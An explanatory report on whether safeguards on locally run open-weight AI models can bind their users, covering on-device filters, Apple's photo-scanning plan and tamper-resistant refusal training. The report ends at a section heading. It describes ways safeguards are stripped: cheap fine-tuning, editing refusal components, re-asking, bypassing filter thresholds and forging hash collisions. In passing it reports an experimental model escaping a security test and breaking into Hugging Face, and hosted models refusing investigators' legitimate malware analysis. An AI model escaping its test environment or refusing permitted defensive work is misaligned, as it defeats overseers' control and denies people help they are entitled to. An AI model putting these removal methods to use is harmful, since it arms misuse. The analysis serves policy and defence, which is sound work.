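# Can safety controls on locally run open-weight AI models be anything but voluntary?

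## What are open-weight models, and what changes when they run on a person's own machine?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Whoever has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese families DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so the public can use it only as a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and which people reach over the internet, as with ChatGPT and Claude.

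Most of what AI companies do to prevent misuse depends on hosting the model. The provider owns the machine, so it can monitor inputs, withhold outputs and close accounts. Nobody has that control over the user of a local model, which is an open-weight model running on hardware the user controls. It is an open question whether any safeguard (any measure against harmful use of a model) on a local model can withstand a user who wants to remove it. In the policy dispute of 2026, some predicted a ban on open weights, while *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposed public funding for safer open-weight models.

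People have ordinary reasons for wanting a model on their own machine. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reviews several: hospitals can anonymize radiology reports without sending them anywhere, lawyers can keep client material confidential, and no provider can raise the price or discontinue the service. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves using a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

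The label "open source" is often applied loosely to these models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An outsider can change such a model freely but has no direct way to check what its developer put into it or left out.

### Training, fine-tuning and running

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and a computer adjusts every weight very slightly to make the correct token more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Models learn most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. The model has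 no entry for a given fact that an engineer could look up and delete.

Fine-tuning continues the same process on a small set of new examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They also use it for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves it with the knowledge needed to answer them. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Sokhansanj notes that a personal device or fairly cheap rented computing is often enough, and that free software with a graphical interface is available.

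To run the model, a program loads the weights into memory and converts the user's text into numbers. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps for the next token. The weights stay the same throughout. They are data, like a very large spreadsheet, and the user chooses the program that reads them. A developer can recommend a program with safety checks, but other programs can read the same file.

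### What the provider gives up

| What a provider can do with a hosted model | What is left of it once someone has the weights |
|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse | The refusals come with the download, but the user can train them away |
| Filter requests and answers with a separate program | The filter works only if the user runs it |
| Log and monitor use | Nothing: the developer receives no record |
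| Ban a user | Nothing: there is no account to close |
| Patch a weakness | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies stay as they were |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies keep working |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, automated classifiers and bans all require control over access. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can apply these measures to their own copy, but not to copies that other people run.

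Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. The other release, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If the same fault had turned up there, OpenAI could have published a corrected model and asked people to switch.

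Sometimes a model that runs only on its developer's servers becomes available to download within days. The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on its own servers in October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by November 4. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model from everyone.

### Which models are really local

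Whether a person can run a given model at home is mostly a question of memory, and a short sum gives a fair estimate. A model's size is its number of parameters, which for this purpose means the number of weights. Each takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte:

memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly train with 16 bits or more per parameter. Quantization then rounds the weights to fewer bits, as one might round 3.14159 to 3.1. Sokhansanj reports that this reduces performance somewhat, though quantized models remain adequate for typical uses. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB.

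| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A laptop |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | A workstation |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | A server cluster |

These figures are minimums, since the machine also needs room for the conversation so far and for other software. The last row is the size of Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training. In the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company gives 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits, of which the model uses only 104 billion for any one token. (Designers call this a mixture of experts: the model contains many specialized blocks and consults a few at a time.)

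The design greatly reduces computation, but the computer still needs access to all 1.4 TB because the next token may need different blocks. A hobbyist could keep the file on a solid-state drive. The 104 billion active parameters take up 52 GB, so a drive that reads 7 GB a second would need over seven seconds per token, or about an hour for a 500-token answer. Keeping the most frequently used blocks in faster memory would shorten that, but the model would still be slower than a typical chatbot.

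Companies, universities and governments with their own servers can run the strongest open-weight models locally, but most individuals can't yet. An individual can rent servers, but then someone else owns the machine. Sokhansanj also distinguishes data centers, which are easier to oversee because they require investment and a physical presence, from laptops with no internet connection, where regulators can see very little.

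### How close open models are to the best closed ones

Open-weight models are months behind the most capable models, so weak safeguards on them matter more than they would if the lag were years. AISI's July analysis of cyber capabilities (the skills needed to attack computer systems) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

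The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The ranges also lack defenders who respond to the attack.

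Closed models had made a large jump in the spring of 2026, and it was unclear whether open ones would follow. In July, UK AISI tested Kimi K3 with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

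The newest result suggests that open models did follow closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while the level of skill available to everyone has risen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

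Measures of general ability mostly give shorter lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the leading open one. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag grows daily until the next open release. CAISI found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in a spring 2026 evaluation. Because the tests and models differ, a range of roughly two to eight months describes the lag better than any single number. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

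All of this concerns the largest open models, which need servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, controls that exist only on hosted models delay access to a new capability by some months for users with servers, and by perhaps a year for someone with a gaming computer.

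### Where a safeguard can sit

Without a provider running the model, a safeguard can go in four remaining places, which differ in what a user must do to remove it.

A safety control can be software that runs beside the model. One example is a filter, a program or small model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. The user can remove it by not running it. Casper and colleagues leave output filters out of their catalog of safeguards specific to open-weight models because users can disable them so easily.

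A safeguard can be trained behavior, mainly refusals. This kind of safeguard is in the weights, so removing it requires changing the model's weights or internal signals. The explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic" because the model still has the knowledge, which is why removal is often easy for someone with the weights. Sometimes removal isn't necessary. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts, but cautioned that people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well it scores.

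Another safeguard is data filtering, in which developers leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. A user who wants the capability then has to find the material and train the model on it. Filtering is difficult because some knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. Much of what helps an attacker break into a network, for example, also helps the person defending it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

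Finally, the safeguard can be built into the device. A chip or operating system could block unapproved models, or it could prove to an outside party which software the machine is running (remote attestation). The owner would have to break the device's protections or find other hardware to avoid the safeguard.

### Voluntary for whom?

A control is voluntary for a person if they can remove it with the money, time and skill they have, and can accept the legal risk and any damage to the model. Voluntariness is a matter of degree, because every known safeguard can be removed. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make tampering onerous. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of effort it withstands before it fails.

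Under this definition, a control can be voluntary for one person and binding on another. Data filtering may bind a user firmly, yet a developer can skip it to save money. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, maintain that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, and report that simple techniques got past the existing ones in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so their claims call for some caution. But if they are right, safeguards were plainly voluntary for Z.ai. Similarly, a phone company could ship a lock that its customers cannot open, then drop it from next year's phone if sales suffer. A law might bind the developer or the device maker but not the user, or the user but not the other two.

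A careless user would never look for a setting to change, so even a simple filter constrains them. It may help, for instance by catching a dangerous request made on impulse. But a careless user can also break a safeguard by accident. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can bring out harmful behavior.

A curious user will spend an evening trying to get around a model's safety controls by following a guide, trying another program or downloading an altered copy. Many of these users have no bad intentions. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Investigators wanted AI help to analyze the malicious code. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the commercial American models refused some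 of the work, so the investigators turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

A determined attacker has money, skill and patience, and weighs the cost of removing a safeguard against the value of the capability it blocks. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Removing a safeguard for a few hundred dollars would add very little to those costs.

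The three are less separate than they look, because only one person has to remove a safeguard that is stored in the weights. Once a skilled user has done that and uploaded the modified model, a curious user only has to download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

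## What can a filter on the device do if the owner can switch it off?

A filter on a local machine only produces a verdict. Another program determines whether that verdict has any effect, and the owner of the machine chooses that program. Filters can therefore do a good deal for owners who want them, but very little to stop an owner who would rather run the model without one.

### From request to verdict

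Suppose someone types a request into a chat program on a laptop. The program first passes the text to a filter model, usually a small language model. The filter's developer has fine-tuned it to output a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", the program shows a refusal. Otherwise the program passes the request to the main model, and it can also run the answer through the filter before showing it to the user.

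NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a filter with 4 billion parameters. In one example, a user sends a photograph and asks, "How can I steal money from here?", and the assistant declines to help. The filter outputs only three lines of text, which label the user's message unsafe, label the response safe, and give the category as illegal activity. These labels have no effect unless a program acts on them.

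Sometimes the user has to install the filter. *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me* (k33g, 2026) explains how to attach IBM's filter Granite Guardian to a local model through hooks, which are points where the host program, Mini Me, lets users add their own steps. A user who can add the filter this way can also remove it.

An owner who doesn't want a filter can turn it off, or keep it running and change the line of code that acts on its label.

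With some newer filters the owner only has to change a setting. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, presents a filter with 3 billion parameters that answers a single yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes physical violence. Whoever runs the filter writes the question. The filter computes a raw score for "yes" and another for "no", then converts them to a number between 0 and 1:

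safety score = e^(yes) ÷ (e^(yes) + e^(no))

If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the result is 0.88. Whoever runs the filter also sets the threshold, and the program blocks any request that scores above it. A threshold of 1 blocks nothing, and neither does a question that no request will match.

These settings exist for good reasons. Mistral AI points out that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. NVIDIA demonstrates a custom policy that lets its filter accept a question about dietary supplements and cholesterol. But anyone else can loosen the filter with the same setting a hospital would use.

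A developer could bundle the model with a chat program that won't start without its filter, but only a locked device would stop the owner from opening the weights in another program. Casper and colleagues still consider it very valuable to release external filters alongside an open-weight model.

### How accurate are the filters?

Developers report accuracy in different ways. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

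F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter that catches 80 of 100 harmful prompts and also flags 40 harmless ones has a recall of 80%, a precision of 67% and an F1 score of 73%.

Several companies offer filters small enough for a personal computer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it (*Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen3Guard. The newest, Musubi's PolicyLM, scores a text against several categories at once and is fast enough for live chat, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026).

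| Filter | Parameters | What its developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (June 2026) | 4 billion | 85–86% of prompts and 85–95% of responses labeled correctly in three text tests |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) | 20 or 120 billion | F1 of 79–83% on two public test sets |
| Shieldstral (August 2026) | 3 billion | Matches or beats open filters up to seven times its size |
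| Qwen3Guard (September 2025) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | State-of-the-art results on major safety benchmarks |

The same filter can score much lower on a harder test. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger version scored 46.3%, slightly more than GPT-5's reasoning model at 43.2%. NVIDIA's filter labeled only 55% of prompts correctly on one test that combines text with images.

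Developers' comparisons of their own filters with competitors' need some care. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 88.5 for its own filter on English responses, against 80.5 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 60.3 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. The lead over Qwen3Guard shrinks from 8 points to about 2 without one of the four test sets, where the scores were 95.4 for OpenGuardrails and 69.8 for Qwen3Guard.

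Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 filters on 79,331 prompts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. Qwen3Guard caught 84% of the unsafe prompts, the most of any filter. Llama Guard caught 33% and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 25%. Larger filters were not reliably better. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", which the testers counted as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's score would have fallen to 47%.

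Qwen3Guard had high recall, but it also flagged about 46% of the prompts that the test treats as safe, a rate calculated from the published results. Ordinary users would probably see a lower rate of false alarms. All the safe prompts came from a single collection of toxic and near-toxic text, which was split at the midpoint of an automated toxicity score, so many of them were borderline.

A more serious limitation is that Harsh and colleagues removed prompts about cybercrime, terrorism and weapons, because they wanted to measure detection of things like violence, harassment and self-harm. Their results are therefore little help in judging the misuse that most worries critics of open weights. But gpt-oss-safeguard scored 38% on their test, which shows that a developer's F1 score of around 80% doesn't guarantee similar performance on someone else's test.

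### What filters do for people who want them

A small company building a homework helper on an open-weight model might want it to be safe for teenagers but have no safety team. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard that cover graphic violence and sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI calls these a starting point and advises developers to combine them with other protections. A developer who adopts them gives every user a safer default, and most users of a homework app will never see the code.

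Filters can also be compulsory for users who don't own the device. A parent or an employer's IT department can hold the administrator password and decide which programs run, so the child or employee can't avoid the filter unless they find another device.

Apple designed a feature of this kind in 2021 for its Messages app. If a parent turned it on, a classifier on the child's phone would blur sexually explicit photos and warn the child before showing or sending one. For children under 13, the parent could also choose to be notified if the child went ahead. Apple (2021) emphasized that it would learn nothing about the messages or the warnings.

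Owners may also want protection from the model's mistakes. Besides detecting harmful content, Granite Guardian can check whether an answer is faithful to the documents the model was given. It can also detect errors in tool calls, the commands an AI agent sends to other software. Owners rarely have a reason to disable a check that stops an agent from running the wrong command on their computer.

A filter uses memory and processing power even when the owner wants it. At 16 bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter filter takes up 8 GB of memory, twice as much as an 8-billion-parameter main model stored at 4 bits. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and demanding to run. On a laptop, someone with no interest in harmful content might remove a filter to make room for a better model. The accuracy tests measure how well filters label content, so they don't establish how much harm filters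 prevent among the people who keep them on.

### Apple's plan to check photos on iPhones

Apple made the best-studied attempt to check content on devices that their owners control. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would look for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo store. This is a form of client-side scanning, in which software checks content on a person's own device, usually before the content is encrypted or uploaded. Most technology companies scanned on their own servers instead.

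Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains the main steps:

1. The phone computes a perceptual hash of each photo on its way to iCloud. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint for a file. A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same if someone resizes the photo, crops it slightly or turns it black and white. Apple named its version NeuralHash.
2. The phone compares the hash with a blinded list of known abuse images. Child-safety organizations supply the hashes, and Apple encrypts them so that the phone's owner can't read them. Apple would include an image only if organizations in two separate jurisdictions had submitted it independently.
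3. The phone creates an encrypted voucher that contains the result of the comparison and a low-resolution copy of the photo, and uploads it with the photo. The cryptography hides the result from the phone.
4. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only after an account exceeds a threshold, initially 30 matches. Below that, Apple can't even count them, because the phone mixes in dummy vouchers.
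5. The servers check the low-resolution copies with a second hash, and an Apple employee then looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which works with the police.

The threshold relies on secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them, just as it takes two points to determine a straight line. Apple's system needed far more than two pieces.

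Apple aimed to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. When it ran NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos, three matched the list by mistake. To be cautious, Apple assumed a higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of at least one false match, so a system that acted on single matches would accuse many innocent people. If the system waits for 30 matches, the chance of wrongly flagging even a library of five million photos is below one in a trillion.

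This calculation assumes that false matches are independent, which might not hold for dozens of nearly identical shots of the same scene. The calculation also covers only accidental matches, and people soon began to produce false matches on purpose.

Apple's iOS 14 already contained a version of NeuralHash. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), outsiders reverse engineered it in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had created collisions, which are different images with the same hash. They could build an image with the same hash as a chosen one, and they published a toolkit so that others could do the same.

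Apple had prepared for such images. It had published a review of possible attacks on August 13 (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021). The second hash was meant to reject photos altered to fool the first, and the employee would catch any that got through.

Apple postponed the launch in early September 2021 anyway. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the critics' report, notes that Apple appears to have withdrawn the most ambitious parts of its system. *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*, a blog post on the cryptography that was started in 2021, added in September 2023 that Apple had scrapped the entire system.

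### The technical objections and Apple's replies

Abelson and colleagues, fourteen specialists in computer security and cryptography, credit Apple with a major engineering effort by top talent but conclude that it still failed to produce a trustworthy design. Some of their objections concern government power over the list of forbidden images, which is a matter of privacy and freedom. The others concern whether a scanner on someone else's device can work at all.

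One problem is evasion. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of the tested images escape detection. A scanner could accept looser matches to compensate, but it would then flag too many innocent photos for people to review. Apple built NeuralHash to withstand ordinary editing, but Apple's review of possible attacks describes no defense against changes designed to defeat the hash. After the collisions appeared, Apple said it would combine several hashes, but other researchers had already shown how to evade combinations.

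Users could also avoid the scanner without any technical skill. Apple stated that a phone with iCloud Photos turned off would not compute hashes. The check was therefore voluntary for anyone who knew this and was willing to give up online photo storage.

Apple had a better answer to the worry about false matches. An attacker who wanted to frame someone with doctored but innocent-looking pictures would have to get more than 30 of them into the victim's iCloud library, fool a second hash that Apple keeps secret, and then convince a human reviewer that the pictures show abuse. Abelson and colleagues respond that Apple could lower the threshold under government pressure. They also suggest that protesters, or people who share abuse images, could flood the system with false matches. The second hash would probably remove most of these before they reached a reviewer, but nobody tested that at full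 scale.

A scanner on the device also gives attackers a copy of the detector. They can submit only limited queries to a server, but on their own phone they can take the software apart and test as many images as they like. Abelson and colleagues cite work on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, that turned hashes back into tiny grayscale pictures in which a face was sometimes recognizable. They accept that NeuralHash leaks much less because its hashes are shorter. Apple's blinded list also prevented people from finding out which images it contained, but it did not protect the hash function.

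Detectors based on machine learning are harder to protect. Researchers have repeatedly extracted training examples from such models. Abelson and colleagues say the only real known defense is to run the model on a trusted server and cut off anyone whose queries look like an attempt to copy it. That defense is unavailable for a filter that people download. An attacker could try thousands of wordings overnight until the filter labeled one "safe". An owner who can switch the filter off doesn't need to do this, but it would be a problem for any plan to lock the filter in place.

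The last technical objection is that scanners create new security holes. In 2009 China required a program called Green Dam on all new PCs. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for political and religious keywords such as "Falun Gong" and reported them. Its code was so faulty that any website a user visited could take control of the computer.

The danger of a scanner depends on where it runs. Inside a single app it has limited access, but people can switch to another app. In the operating system it can watch everything, and so can an attacker who takes it over. Apple chose a middle position, letting the scanner see only photos on their way to iCloud. Apple also shipped the same signed software to every user and promised not to update the list separately. Abelson and colleagues agree that this made a disaster like Green Dam much less likely. However, because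 the scanner saw only photos being uploaded, users could escape it by turning off uploads.

### Where the comparison with AI filters breaks down

Apple ran the photo service, so it could make the check a condition of using the service and close the accounts of people it caught. The developer of a local model can't enforce a check this way, because someone who has the weights needs nothing more from the developer.

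Apple also kept half of the check on its own servers. The phone had no access to the match results, so its owner couldn't use the system to find out which photos to hide. An AI filter on a laptop can't keep its result secret in the same way, because the program that blocks requests needs the result, and the owner can read anything that program can read.

The tasks are also very different. Apple's system checked whether a photo was a copy of one on a list. People can phrase a dangerous request in endless ways, so a list of known prompts would miss many of them. A filter has to judge what the text means and often what the person intends to do with it.

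This greatly affects the error rate. Apple measured 3 false matches in 100 million photos. NVIDIA ran its filter on three collections of exam questions, documents and diagrams that it assumed to be harmless, and the filter flagged between 0.1% and 6% of the items in each. Even the lowest of these rates is more than 30,000 times Apple's. The materials are too different for a precise comparison, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

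Apple's threshold would not solve the problem. Someone who sends 50 prompts a day, or about 18,000 a year, would set off an average of 18 false alarms a year at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and nearly 550 at 3%. False alarms also fall repeatedly on the same people. Abelson and colleagues discuss a list of about 5,000 suspicious words that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to search text. They expect that if every phone searched for those words, hunters, gun collectors and writers would be reported. A chemistry teacher could exceed a threshold of 30 in a few weeks of preparing lessons.

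Apple's choices fit this distinction. It used hash matching for the system that could lead to a report to the authorities. For the warnings in Messages, it needed a classifier that could recognize new images, and it designed that feature to send no reports to Apple or the police.

### A million false alarms a day

The problem is worse when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose people send local models a billion prompts a day and one in a million is seriously harmful. Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. These round numbers are illustrative, but such a filter is good by the standard of the test results above.

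| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Missed or passed | 100 | about 999 million |

The filter raises 900 true alarms and about a million false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. The general formula, for a share b of harmful prompts, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f, is:

share of alarms that are real = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

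Checking all the alarms would take 2,000 reviewers if each could check 500 a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about one in 1.1 million. Abelson and colleagues make the same argument about messaging services, where a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would leave millions of messages to assess.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, nearly half of the alarms would be real. Insults might be that common, but prompts from people planning a biological attack would be far rarer than one in a million.

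If a second filter had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would reduce the million false alarms to about 1,000 and keep 810 of the 900 true ones. Reviewers could handle that many alarms. But two filters that learned from similar examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the chemistry teacher would probably set off both.

Whether a million false alarms a day is tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If the filter only blocks, the harm is small and spread widely. Someone who sends 50 prompts a day would see a mistaken refusal about once every three weeks. They would notice immediately and could rephrase the request or turn the filter off. Ponak and colleagues recall how AOL's profanity filter kept residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up in 1996 because the town's name contains a four-letter profanity. This was annoying, but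 the people affected could see that something had gone wrong and complain. But blocking can do real damage when the need is urgent, for example if a filter mistakes a question about an overdose for an attempt to cause one.

If the filter reports what it flags, each false alarm sends a private conversation to a stranger and puts an innocent person under suspicion. That person may never find out, and so never get to correct the mistake. With these numbers, there would be about a million false alarms a day to catch 900 harmful prompts, many of which might come from people who were only curious.

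Reporting also depends on the owner's cooperation. A laptop with no internet connection sends no reports, and a modified program can send false ones. The recipient could trust a report only with proof of which software the laptop was running.

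## Can refusals be trained in so firmly that users cannot remove them?

Unlike a filter, a trained refusal is part of the weights, so a user has to change the model or find an altered copy to get rid of it. With most open-weight models, this is easy. Since at least 2023, researchers have been trying to make removal harder, and their methods can help against weak or accidental tampering. But in independent tests, no method has reliably stopped a skilled user without badly damaging the model's abilities.

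### Why refusals come off so easily

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it is likely to refuse such requests. The model keeps its knowledge and only needs to change how it begins its answers.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that refusal training had changed the first few tokens of an answer far more than the later ones, in both Llama and Google's Gemma models. Refusals often open with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and what follows is usually harmless. Even models without refusal training appeared safe when their answers started with such a phrase.

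Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusal training raises the chance of a refusing first word from 5% to 99%, so the model declines almost every harmful request. The training has barely changed what the model would write after a helpful opening, so anything that lowers that chance again also brings back the old answers.

Users can remove refusals by training the model further or by changing its internal signals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews research that traced refusals to a small share of a model's components. In one of the studies, safety training changed how the model represents refusal but preserved its representations of knowledge. A user who changes only the components responsible for refusals can therefore keep most of what makes the model useful.

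An early demonstration used Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards and cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The altered model would then answer nearly any harmful request, from bomb-making to malware. Ten examples could not have taught the model all of that, so it must have learned it before the fine-tuning.

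Removal has since become easier for people without training in the field. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that it had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (syndicated in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also gave dangerous answers. Google replied that the technique was a known challenge for all open models.

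*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that this evidence comes from selected models and settings and doesn't establish that safety training affects only style. A different kind of training might change a model's behavior more deeply.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed the best-known attempt, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer attacks the model repeatedly during training and penalizes it whenever an attack succeeds. A second penalty applies if the model loses useful abilities. Training looks for the weights that make the sum of the two as small as possible:

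minimize over θ: λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights |
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them |
| E | The average over attacks drawn from a set that the developer has chosen |
| D_TR | Examples that test whether the safeguard still works |
| L_TR | The tamper-resistance penalty, which is high when the safeguard fails on those examples after the attack |
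| D_retain | Ordinary text that represents the abilities worth keeping |
| L_retain | The penalty for getting worse at ordinary text |
| λ_TR, λ_retain | Two numbers that set how much each penalty counts |

L_retain combines the usual error in predicting the next token with a measure of how far the model's internal signals on ordinary text have drifted since this training began.

The procedure runs as follows:

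1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. The computer picks an attack from the set and applies several steps of harmful fine-tuning to the current weights.
3. It measures L_TR on the attacked version. It may repeat this with other attacks and take the average.
4. It measures L_retain on the version before the attack.
5. It adjusts the version before the attack slightly to reduce both penalties, then goes back to step 2.

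The fifth step requires a shortcut because calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the attacked version would mean tracing that change through every step of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

The developer sets the λ values according to how much ability they are willing to give up for tamper resistance. Suppose one candidate model has an L_TR of 4 and an L_retain of 2, while another has 1 and 3. If both λ values are 1, the totals are 6 and 4, so training favors the second model, which is more tamper-resistant but less able. If the developer lowers λ_TR to 0.25, the totals become 3 and 3.25, and training favors the first. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless.

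The choice of L_TR also mattered. When the researchers chose it to maximize the attacker's prediction errors, the errors rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again, so the attacker recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, they switched to a penalty that pushes the attacked model toward maximum uncertainty, with probability spread evenly over the possible next tokens. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step. For refusals, they used a penalty that makes the model more likely to decline than to comply.

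Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of which they had not used in training, and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. In each step, the computer processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might train for 500 steps, for example. Someone who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost could build a model without safeguards anyway.

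### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

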